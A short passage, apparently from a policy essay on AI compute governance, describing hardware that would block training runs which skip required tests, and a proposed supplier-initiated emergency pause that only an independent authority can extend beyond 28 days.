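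Chips could eventually enforce some rules themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would block further training if a lab skipped or failed a required test. The supplier would have no discretion, but whoever set the devices' rules would gain great power over every lab that used them.

Until such a system or law exists, a short private pause could give a public authority time to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a brief emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, which would limit the damage a mistaken or self-interested supplier could do. In the example above, the supplier would notify the authority on day 0, and the lab could resume the run if the authority had not ordered an extension by day 28.
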